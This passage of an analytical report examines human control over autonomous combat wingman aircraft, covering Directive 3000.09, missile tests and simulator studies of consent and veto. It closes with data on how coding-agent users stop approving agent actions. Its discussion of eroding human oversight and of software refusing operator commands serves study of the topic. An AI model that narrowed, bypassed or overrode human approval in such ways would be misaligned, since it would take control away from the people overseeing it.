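On the same day, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the office that buys the Air Force's aircraft, told a conference that connecting all these aircraft could overwhelm the people directing them. "I think we risk drowning people in the data," he said (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). He said operators in general already faced more than they could handle in real time, and that for CCAs the choice of "where to point, what to shoot" had to become largely intuitive.

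Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president, had reached a similar view after flying in a jet with a tablet for controlling drones. He found that "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons and think about a second aircraft. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, said in 2024 that a tablet might be the fastest way to begin experiments but not the final answer. Both men worked for companies that sell such systems and had reason to praise them, which makes their doubts more credible. Andy Blythe had found four aircraft manageable in the Tornado trial, but his data link gave him less information than a modern fighter's would.

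The fan-out formula counts the time a person needs to instruct machines, while Cropsey's warning concerns the time needed to take in what they send back. Suppose a pilot can spare 20 seconds a minute for the wingmen, and each wingman sends four messages a minute that take three seconds to read. The next table shows the reading time under several remedies, for one aircraft and for the 3:1 and 8:1 ratios that officials and companies have proposed.

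| Arrangement | One CCA | Three CCAs | Eight CCAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four messages a minute, 3 seconds each | 12 s | 36 s | 96 s |
| Better display: four messages, 1.5 seconds each | 6 s | 18 s | 48 s |
| Wider delegation: one message, 3 seconds | 3 s | 9 s | 24 s |
| Both | 1.5 s | 4.5 s | 12 s |

With these numbers, a pilot can manage one aircraft without any change. Managing three requires either a better display or wider delegation, and managing eight requires both. The figures are invented, but reading messages, like giving approvals, adds to the pressure to delegate.

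Flying fewer CCAs per pilot is the most cautious remedy, but it conflicts with the reason for buying them. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready CCAs by 2032 and eventually 1,000. If all of its roughly 185 F-22s directed two CCAs each at the same time, which could never happen, they would use only 370. The Air Force is considering the F-16, F-35A and F-15 as additional controllers. It could also assign some CCAs to operators who do not have to fly, like the one on the Australian E-7A. Using such operators seems the most promising way to keep more decisions with people, although a large radar aircraft has to stay farther from the enemy and depends on a longer radio link.

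A better display can help the pilot, but it also gives the software some more authority. If three CCAs detect 40 aircraft between them and the screen shows the six most important, software has decided which 34 the pilot will not consider. The pilot can still choose a target from those six intuitively, as Cropsey wants, but the choice depends on the software's ranking. An aircraft missing from the screen is also much harder to notice than a wrong map, which crews using the Army's helicopter associate could change back.

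Of the remedies, wider delegation could go furthest with the least open discussion. A team might first stop a wingman from reporting each turn, then let it change its patrol route without asking, and later let it choose which unknown aircraft to investigate. Each change would remove a message that pilots found annoying, and each could be sensible. Together they would shift much of the planning to the software without anyone having decided to do so, which this report calls delegation creep. Nothing published shows that this has happened with the CCAs. Cropsey did not call for it; he asked for tools that would make decisions simple and fast, and warned against "reckless driving".

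The Air Force has not settled how much autonomy it wants in tactical aircraft. Brown, in a paper from the Air Force's Air University, describes an internal struggle between people who doubt that fully autonomous tactical aircraft are feasible or wise and a prominent group that wants to move rapidly towards them. The second group can argue from workload that software should make the decisions pilots have no time to make, whether or not it makes them better than pilots would.

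### When the data link fails

Even a well-designed display is useless if it receives no data. When larger military drones lose contact, they usually follow a plan loaded before take-off, which has them fly to a holding point, try to reconnect, and go home if they can't. The Air Force has said little in public about what the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A would do if they lost contact. Have Raider's software had to handle a loss of communications as early as 2017, so wingman developers are familiar with the problem.

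For a combat aircraft, every rule has a cost that an enemy can exploit by jamming.

| Rule after losing the link | What jamming achieves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | Removes the wingman from the fight | The crewed fighter loses its support |
| Circle and wait | Keeps the wingman in one place | It becomes an easy target |
| Finish the current task | Little at first | The pilot can't cancel the task |

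The best rule for a wingman that loses contact probably differs by task. On patrol, it can keep searching for aircraft without much danger to others. If it is flying close to an F-22, it should first move away, since neither aircraft can signal its next move to the other. In an attack, the Pentagon's 2012 directive bars a drone that has lost contact from choosing new targets for its semi-autonomous weapons.

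Designers also have to decide how long the link must be down before the wingman treats it as lost. If a jammer blocks the link for 20 seconds in every minute, a wingman that reacts after ten seconds will start its lost-link plan once a minute and abandon it ten seconds later, when the link returns. A wingman that waits 30 seconds will never start the plan, but an order to stop could reach it 20 seconds late, after it has flown another five kilometres at 250 metres per second. A program using the 30-second limit could report, correctly by its own definition, that its wingman never lost contact in such a test.

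The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps are working on common control systems so that their operators can pass drones to one another during a mission, according to Trevithick. A CCA that lost contact with its F-22 could then take orders from another fighter or a ship, if it still had a working link to one of them. The software would have to continue alone less often, but the services would need a rule for who is in charge if the F-22 reconnects and orders a patrol after the new controller has already sent the CCA to attack.

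## Who decides to release a weapon, 2012 to 2026

Both of the US Air Force's CCA types fired their first missiles in 2026. The Air Force says that a person will always decide whether a CCA releases a weapon. How much control this gives the person depends on which part of a missile shot they decide, because pilots had handed several parts to machines long before anyone built an uncrewed wingman.

### Eight steps in a missile shot

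The table shows the usual arrangement in a modern crewed fighter when the pilot fires an AIM-120, a radar-guided missile, at an aircraft too far away to see.

| Step | What it involves | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finding an object in the sky | Sensors, automatically |
| Track | Working out its path | Software, automatically |
| Identify | Deciding whether it is hostile | Software offers evidence, and the pilot or a controller judges it |
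| Choose the target | Picking an object to attack | The pilot or a controller |
| Assign the shooter | Picking the aircraft that will fire | The flight leader or a controller |
| Authorise | Permitting the attack | The pilot, within rules that commanders set |
| Release | Firing the missile | The pilot presses a button, and software launches the missile |
| Guide | Steering it to the target | The missile, with updates from the fighter |

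Machines do most of the work at the beginning and end of the process, while people make the decisions in the middle. Those decisions already depend on software. For example, a fighter can send a coded radio query to an unknown aircraft, and the right reply identifies it as a friend. No reply could mean the aircraft is an enemy or a friend with broken equipment.

A small part of target selection also happens automatically after the last human decision. The AIM-120 flies towards the target's predicted position, then searches with its own radar. If another aircraft has strayed into that airspace, the missile may home on it without anyone approving the change of target.

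In a single-seat fighter, one press of a button both authorises the attack and releases the missile. With a wingman, an operator can authorise the attack and leave the aircraft to choose when to fire.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023.

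The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, determine when to fire and guide the missile.

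A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft does not. This distinction greatly affects what one order can cover.

| Order to a wingman | Class | What the software could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at that aircraft now | Semi-autonomous | How to guide the missile |
| Engage that flight of four | Semi-autonomous | Which of the four to fire at first, and when |
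| Engage any fighter of that model in this area | Autonomous | Which aircraft to attack, and when |

With the second order, a single human decision could lead to four missile launches. The Air Force's promise is stricter than the directive if it requires a separate human decision for each missile, but not if a human only has to order the engagement.

The two definitions also differ in that one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what people intend it to do. A wingman whose software can pick targets, but whose operators always pick them, seems to fit both. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap as the Pentagon adds AI to its weapons.

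### Why it doesn't require approval for each shot

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the text recalls in War on the Rocks that people misread the 2012 version in opposite ways. Advocacy groups seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many inside the department believed it had banned autonomous weapons.

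The wording allows people to make the judgment before the shot. Before development, reviewers check that people can exercise that judgment in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A ship's captain who expects a missile attack might switch on a gun that fires at incoming missiles automatically. The captain has judged the danger, the area and the likely targets, but nobody approves each burst. Requiring approval for each one would make such a gun useless against several missiles at once.

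The phrase's flexibility is also its main weakness. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that neither version explains what an "appropriate level" is. Two officials could therefore apply the rule to the same wingman in good faith and disagree, with one requiring approval for each missile and the other accepting a plan approved before takeoff.

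### What needs senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

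Reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its operators intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or request more input from an operator. Reviewers also check how the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. A weapon that has passed needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or expected targets change substantially.

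Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Officials only have to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. The Air Force could replace a CCA's mission autonomy with another company's package without a senior review, as long as officials still judged the aircraft semi-autonomous. The need for review therefore depends on a judgment that officials make out of public view.

The directive also exempts from senior review supervised autonomous weapons that target equipment to defend bases and crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 text added a similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, without limiting it to sudden or massed attacks. Read literally, this might exempt a supervised mode in which a CCA shoots at whatever attacks it. The Air Force's promise currently rules out such a mode, but the directive does not clearly do so.

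The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how well the review works, because there are no public examples. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

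### From the 2012 text to the 2026 rewrite

The Pentagon's own article on the 2023 directive, Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), presents it as a modest update that left the core unchanged. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) agrees that the revision was not radical, but calls the result inadequate.

In 2012 the Department of Defense required that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, it must not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. The effect is probably small, since a weapon that chose new targets after losing contact would be autonomous by definition and would usually need senior review. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction for when a wingman is most likely to be on its own.

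A bigger change may be under way. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the latest public text is from 2023.

The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Requiring a person's consent before a wingman fires would meet that definition, but so would giving the person only a veto. An update could therefore follow the memorandum and still let a wingman fire unless somebody stopped it.

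Democratic senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He asked how the new text would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also warned that enemies might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause accidents, because an accident could lead to the United States losing access to foreign bases or airspace.

### Four uncrewed aircraft fire missiles

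Australia and Turkey fired missiles from uncrewed fighters before the United States did. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force used an MQ-28 to strike a "fighter-class target drone" with an AIM-120. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) mentions a similar test by Turkey's Kızılelma. Neither account identifies who chose the target or authorised the shot.

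There is more information about the YFQ-44A, which fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert in a test that the Air Force revealed in July 2026. The target was "digital", meaning that the missile was real but the aircraft it was aimed at was simulated. An Anduril vice president described the sequence to Breaking Defense:

1. The aircraft took off from Edwards Air Force Base.
2. Anduril's Lattice software received a target track.
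3. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target.
4. The aircraft fired.

The operator therefore authorised the attack. The account omits where the track came from and whether the operator had other tracks to choose from. Because the target was simulated, the test team must have decided in advance what could be attacked.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* contains two statements about authority that are hard to reconcile. It states that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapon programs, as saying such tests confirm that CCAs can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

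White may have meant only that, after an order to fire, the aircraft prepares and launches the missile by itself, much as a crewed fighter does when its pilot presses the button. He could also have meant that the pilot sets limits, such as a target, an area and a five-minute period, and the aircraft fires when its software rates the shot as good. Both are semi-autonomous under the directive if the pilot has selected the specific target, although in the second case the pilot may no longer be watching when the missile launches.

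The YFQ-42A followed in November, also firing an AIM-120 at a digital target over the Mojave. The missile came from the aircraft's internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). According to the Air Force release that Rogoway quotes, earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out "operator commands" precisely. The quoted passages do not identify who selected the target or gave the order to fire.

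### Has the boundary held?

In one sense, people have kept the decision to release a weapon, even as software took over display management, route planning and dogfighting. The Pilot's Associate prepared attacks and left the pilot to fire, the Tornado pilot authorised simulated bombing in 2007, and an operator ordered the YFQ-44A's shot in 2026.

But these cases are weak evidence about what will happen in combat. The American test teams supplied a single simulated target, so the software could not have nominated an airliner or a friendly jet. There is no published evidence that an enemy was jamming the link or that the operator was flying a fighter through an attack at the time. A rule may be much harder to follow in a war than on a test range.

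The meaning of consent can also change while the rule stays the same. Suppose a wingman and an enemy aircraft are flying towards each other at a combined 600 metres per second. The software nominates the target at 60 kilometres, and the shot stops being useful at 48 kilometres. The operator has

12,000 ÷ 600 = 20 seconds

to decide. If the software takes another 12 seconds to check its identification before it makes the nomination, the operator has eight. The software may be more accurate as a result, but the person has less time to find its remaining mistakes.

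Giving operators less time to review targets could greatly increase the number of wrong attacks. Suppose the software nominates 100 targets and five are wrong. An operator with 20 seconds spots four of the five, while one with eight seconds spots only one. Wrong attacks rise from one to four, yet the records would list human approval for every shot in both cases. To test whether operators still have control, an air force would need to measure how often they reject bad nominations, for example by inserting false ones in exercises.

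Software can also narrow the choice before the operator sees it, for example by displaying only the highest-ranked aircraft. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the lethal decision is moving into the software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once. It contends that people still apply the directive's definition mainly to drones and missiles, and that the definition should cover this software too.

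That seems right for software that can order an attack by itself. The paper's new definition is less clearly useful where a person still approves the attack. Like the old one, it covers anything able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, which excludes software that makes a recommendation and waits. A rule about narrowed choices would have to address the recommendation itself. It might require the display to show what the software left out and why.

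### The case for supervision

In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, proposes that flight leaders monitor autonomous wingmen and direct them only when necessary, instead of controlling them closely. Keeping one remotely piloted aircraft on station around the clock takes about 200 people and a continuous high-capacity data link. The link also delays every command, and an enemy may disrupt it.

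However, the best-known argument for supervision would still require flight leaders to verify and consent to any use of weapons. It therefore supports the Air Force's current promise.

The CSIS paper goes further. It expects people to move "eventually onto the loop rather than in it", which means watching and intervening instead of approving. It argues that waiting carries a risk, because Russia is learning from autonomous systems it already uses in Ukraine. But it also says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, which weakens this argument.

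The strongest argument for letting wingmen fire under supervision is that they may need to fire before a pilot can consent. If three enemy missiles are heading for an F-22, for example, its pilot may not have time to approve the three shots a wingman needs to intercept them. Intercepting missiles puts few people at risk, and the directive already exempts some defensive weapons of this kind from senior review.

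Jamming is a less convincing reason to delegate weapon release, though advocates of autonomy often cite it. If an enemy blocks the link, the pilot can't approve a shot, but a supervisor can't stop one either. Anyone who wants wingmen to keep firing after losing contact is asking for automatic release and should have to defend that.

### The case for human consent

A consent rule is easy for pilots to understand and makes clear who is responsible for each attack. It also makes sense because missing a chance to fire is usually better than hitting an airliner. CCAs should often fly near their controlling fighter, so the link that carries the pilot's consent may be shorter and harder to jam than a satellite link to an operator on another continent.

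Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, adds that a machine can collect data and rank targets, but what matters most at a given moment can depend on politics, international relations and the likely effects of violence. Visser, who serves in the Australian Defence Force, would let MQ-28s make small manoeuvres on their own while an F-35A mission commander kept authority over lethal force. Visser's scenarios are hypothetical, so they illustrate this arrangement but don't test it.

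The Air Force can change the American promise, because it appears as a "foundational principle" in a press release and the directive does not require it. Political signals are also mixed. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic early in 2026, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was not about CCAs, but it suggests that officials wanted to keep such weapons as an option.

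### The case for binding limits

Supporters of binding limits can point to the 2026 memorandum, a single presidential order that gave the Pentagon three months to rewrite a policy that had governed these weapons since 2012. A law would be harder to change. A treaty would also restrain rivals, which would weaken the argument that the United States must automate because others will.

A Senate committee approved a partial version of this in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. As Liang describes it, the draft would put the existing review process into law and require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would not require approval for each shot. The draft also urges the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons, and the House version gives the department more discretion.

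Governments do not even agree on which phrase to use for human control of weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states, not including Australia, supported "meaningful human control" in September 2025. British rules refer to "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Each phrase leaves unclear whether one approval may cover four missiles.

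A treaty would be hard to enforce. A software change could switch a wingman overnight from firing only with consent to firing unless vetoed, and an inspector looking at the aircraft would see no difference. Records of target selection like those in the Senate draft would help if governments were willing to show them to outsiders.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They asked their expert group to draft elements of an agreement, without specifying whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. In November 2026 the governments decided to develop international rules.

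The drafters will have to decide which steps of an attack need a person. If they require only that someone authorise the attack, an operator could approve strikes by a flight of four aircraft with one command, choosing targets from a list that software had already shortened. If they require a person to select each target and approve each release, the rule would be stricter than the current American directive and would limit how many armed wingmen one pilot could use at once.

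## Simulator studies of what crews will hand over

A rule that a person must approve each attack is only useful if the person checks the proposal first. Air forces publish very little about how often their pilots do this, so most of the evidence comes from simulators, where researchers can change who makes a decision, plant mistakes in the software and count how many people notice.

### An autonomous pilot for a surveillance crew

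In a Georgia Tech experiment published in 2024, software flew a surveillance aircraft and the only person aboard worked as an intelligence analyst. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, analysed results from 27 people, 22 of whom had no flight experience.

In *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had participants sit in a mock cabin and look for armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo boats. The aircraft had to fly near every ship to classify it, but took damage if it came within an enemy's weapon range. Participants could click on a map to send the aircraft somewhere. They tried four modes, each with ten slow ships and again with twenty faster ones. The paper describes who was in charge in each mode and what participants thought of that arrangement.

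| Mode | Choosing the route | Staying out of weapon range | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | The software flies a search pattern but always obeys a click | Person | Neutral |
| Collaborative | The software can refuse a click, without explanation | Person | Negative |
| Collision avoidance | The person decides, and the software steers around enemy ships on the way | Shared | Clear favourite |
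| Search optimisation | The software suggests a better pattern on request, for the person to accept or reject | Person | Neutral |

Participants liked collision avoidance because they kept authority over navigation while the software helped protect the aircraft. The collaborative mode frustrated them most, and in interviews they mainly blamed the lack of explanations. But the software never explained a refusal, so the experiment can't show how much of the frustration came from being refused and how much from not knowing why.

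The participants' favourite mode also limited what they could do. If they clicked on a point beyond an enemy ship, the aircraft took a different path there than they might have expected. Participants seem to have accepted a limit that adjusted their command more readily than one that rejected it.

### When the software found no safe path

The collision avoidance mode used a filter of the kind that engineers put around learned flying software. Many times a second, it looked for the command closest to the requested one that would keep the aircraft outside every enemy's weapon range. In simplified form, the rule for each ship is

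closing speed ≤ *k* × distance to the edge of its range.

If *k* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 2,000 metres from the edge may approach at up to 200 metres per second, but at 500 metres it may approach at only 50, so it has to turn and fly around. With one ship, there is nearly always a command that satisfies every limit, but with twenty moving ships, the danger areas can overlap or close in on the aircraft until there is none.

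This happened a few times in the busy missions. The software gave no warning and flew on into weapon range, and the aircraft took damage unless the participant noticed and rerouted it. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, attribute five unusually high damage scores to these failures. Collision avoidance still reduced damage overall in the busy missions and made results more consistent, but the missions took longer.

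Participants may also have known less about what was going on when they used collision avoidance. After busy missions, only 44.4% correctly answered a question about the situation, compared with 70.3% in waypoint mode. The gap is about seven people, each answering one question, and some of it could come from harder questions. One example for waypoint mode asked how many enemy ships had appeared, while one for collision avoidance asked which quarter of the area had the fewest ships.

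Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control display just as much with collision avoidance as without it, so those who missed a failure had not stopped looking at the screen. This is a problem for any system that treats gaze as proof of attention. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Richard Agbeyibor* summarises later work in which the software widened its safety margins when the operator looked away from the display. That improved safety, but it would not help an operator who was looking at the display and still missed the problem.

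### Does pressing "confirm" make people check?

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, compared four divisions of authority directly in Air Force-funded research published in 2022. Their 41 participants, more than half with no drone experience, each supervised four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes. Participants had to make sure each soldier was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose the route with no enemies. They flew one five-minute mission under each setting:

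- **Manual:** the participant chose the label.
- **Advice:** the software suggested a label, and the participant selected one from a menu.
- **Consent:** the software selected the label in the menu, and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the software applied the label, and the participant could correct it afterwards. In the terms used earlier, this is automatic action.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | "Veto" |
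|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose the wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Advice and consent gave people the same information, with the same number of mistakes. Consent differed mainly in saving them a menu selection, yet it cut their workload by nearly seven points and added about one correct target per mission.

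As the software took over more of the work, more of its wrong labels went uncorrected, and most went uncorrected under "veto". Rebensky and colleagues interpret this as complacency and cite a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which consent also worked better than manual control or fuller automation.

Consent looks less protective in the overall scores. The drones missed two of 26 targets and mislabeled two of the 24 they found. If the scores count all 26, a participant who did nothing under "veto" would have got 22 right, or 85%, about the same as people scored by hand. The average veto score of 88.5% equals 23 targets, so participants corrected a net total of about one of the four mistakes. Under consent they corrected only slightly more, although they had to confirm every label.

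Trained pilots might do much better than volunteers with ten minutes of instruction, especially if they believed that a mistake could kill someone. They might also do worse under fire. But the experiment gives reason to doubt that requiring a click is enough to make people check.

### Fighter pilots with four wingmen

Two experiments used people much closer to those who will direct CCAs. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes one led by Joseph Lyons, who had earlier studied test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each monitored four simulated CCAs for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one CCA was unreliable.

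The faulty aircraft increased the pilots' workload but did not noticeably reduce their trust in the other three. This suggests pilots can judge wingmen individually, though doing so takes more attention. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest loss of trust, and Lyons said other researchers needed to repeat the result.

The other experiment tested what happens when the wingmen's information is wrong. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience in an F-16 simulator with four CCAs. Each mission had five possible air defence sites, some of them decoys. A tablet combined the CCAs' sensor readings into a confidence score, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could also open each CCA's readings to check the score.

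Participants noticed bad recommendations. Average trust was 3.82 out of 5 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in those with mostly bad ones, and participants followed the bad ones less often. But they still identified fewer sites correctly when the recommendations were bad, even though they could check the readings. After each decision, a report told them whether they had been right, which a pilot in combat might not get.

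Scielzo and Lin also found that the first few recommendations largely set participants' trust for the rest of the mission. That would be dangerous if a wingman's sensors worked well at first and an enemy later deceived them. However, the paper gives two conflicting schedules of good and bad recommendations for two of its four missions, so the finding needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

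Dividing the work by role may reduce the need for such checks. In a 2019 experiment, 24 people managed several simulated uncrewed vehicles defending a base, each with a human or software teammate. In one arrangement the operator supervised and directed the teammate, and in the other each had a separate role. Teams with separate roles performed better on every measure, with less workload. Software teammates did as well as human ones, but participants trusted the humans more and rated them more reliable.

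### Offers to take over

STAR-SKY is a simulator for testing assistance that changes during a flight. The French company Thales developed it with French and American air force researchers. The participant flies a Rafale fighter, attacks three ground targets, refuels in the air and avoids missiles. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compared flying without help, with a simple autopilot that the participant could switch on, and with AI that offered to take over. Participants could accept or reject each offer.

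| | No help | Autopilot | AI offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |
| Alertness, out of 5 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

The improvement in alertness is surprising, since people often become less attentive when a machine does more. Perhaps deciding whether to accept an offer keeps a pilot involved. But the results come from a pilot study without statistical tests, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants. Most of the averages are consistent with eight flights per condition, so there may have been as few as four people.

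The order of the flights is a bigger problem. Participants flew without help, then with the autopilot, then with the AI, and then repeated the sequence. Only details such as map coordinates and radio frequencies changed between missions, so in each round participants had the most practice by the time they flew with the AI. That practice probably accounts for some of the improvement.

None of these experiments measured how quickly a person takes over after a failure. Endsley and Kiris studied this "out-of-the-loop" problem in 1995. According to a summary by Agbeyibor and colleagues, full automation caused more problems in that experiment than partial automation, and partial automation caused more than manual control.

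Designers may be able to offset some of this. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) put pilots in real aircraft with simulated autonomy and tested a system meant to help them divide their attention between watching the autonomy and other combat tasks. With the system on, the pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and reported less workload. But better performance on other tasks doesn't establish that a pilot would catch a failure.

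### Liking a setting and doing well with it

In some cases, participants' preferences matched their performance fairly well. Rebensky's participants rated consent the most effective, and they also labelled the most targets correctly with it. The mode that participants in the Georgia Tech study liked best reduced damage.

In other cases the two diverged. Participants rated advice the least effective setting, well below manual control, yet nobody using advice chose the wrong convoy route, while four people did so under manual control. That difference could be chance, but the low rating clearly wasn't a response to bad route choices. In the Georgia Tech experiment, people rated their own performance highest in the mode that frustrated them most. Perhaps having to argue with the software made them feel more involved, although their self-ratings don't show that they performed well.

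In the most worrying divergence, participants said collision avoidance put their minds at ease and let them concentrate on classifying ships, as intended, but some then missed its failures. Asking crews which setting they prefer would not reveal this. Adding the missing warning would be easy, but a designer would first have to know that the software could fail silently.

Preferences can also depend on how designers describe the choices. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) asked two naval experts to compare two levels of automation for uncrewed boats, then two more to assess a mixture. The experts preferred more automation for gathering information than for actions that could escalate a conflict. The design reserves "human-approved execution" for those actions, but it also lets the boats act when a visible countdown expires, which gives the human only a veto.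 An expert who endorsed "human approval" might not have meant to endorse that.

### From volunteers to commanders

Many of the participants were unlike the crews whose choices the studies are meant to explain. Their average age was 23 in the Georgia Tech experiment and 24 in Rebensky's. Experience could make crews either more or less willing to delegate. Scielzo and Lin's pilots were more inclined to trust technology than the novices were, but they were also about 17 years older on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether flying experience made the difference.

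The experiments are also limited evidence of what crews will hand over, because researchers usually assigned the automation setting and asked for opinions afterwards, which may not predict use. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, who tested 17 active-duty military aviators in a simulator, note that how closely stated trust matches actual use of automation remains unclear.

Crews' preferences can explain only some of the decisions that programs made. Task allocation was cut from Boeing's 1998 helicopter trial for lack of time and money, faulty accident statistics held up Auto GCAS, and the Air Force's rule on weapon release is a matter of policy. The Georgia Tech result does resemble pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS, since in both cases people welcomed protection that left them in charge of the mission. That makes it more plausible that crews' attitudes influenced what the Air Force fielded and when,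 but it doesn't show that they determined either.

The same simulators could give commanders more useful evidence for deciding whether to widen delegation. Squadron pilots could choose their own settings before each mission and change them in flight, while researchers recorded their choices and how many planted errors they caught. Paul and colleagues suggest recording the percentage of takeovers in future work. If pilots accepted nearly every offer, including the planted bad ones, the commander would have a reason not to delegate more, even if the pilots liked the system.

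## How delegation to AI agents widens in software, offices and medicine

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies that make coding agents, which write and change software, can count how often people approve the agents' proposals, while air forces publish almost nothing comparable about pilots. Anthropic, which makes a coding agent, has also planted dangerous proposals among ordinary ones and counted how many people noticed.

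### What programmers stop approving

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's coding agent at first asked for consent before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). Users could change the setting to let it act automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users in data from late 2025 and early 2026. A "turn" is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

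| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. The Decoder counters that they don't intervene much more often than new users. Over 20 turns, a new user would interrupt once and an experienced one about twice. The figures also don't count the mistakes that went by without an interruption.

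They also don't prove that individual users changed their minds. The study compares only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks it came partly from users' growing trust and ambition. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

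Anthropic also studied agents that its customers had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step becomes impractical, as it does for a pilot with eight wingmen.

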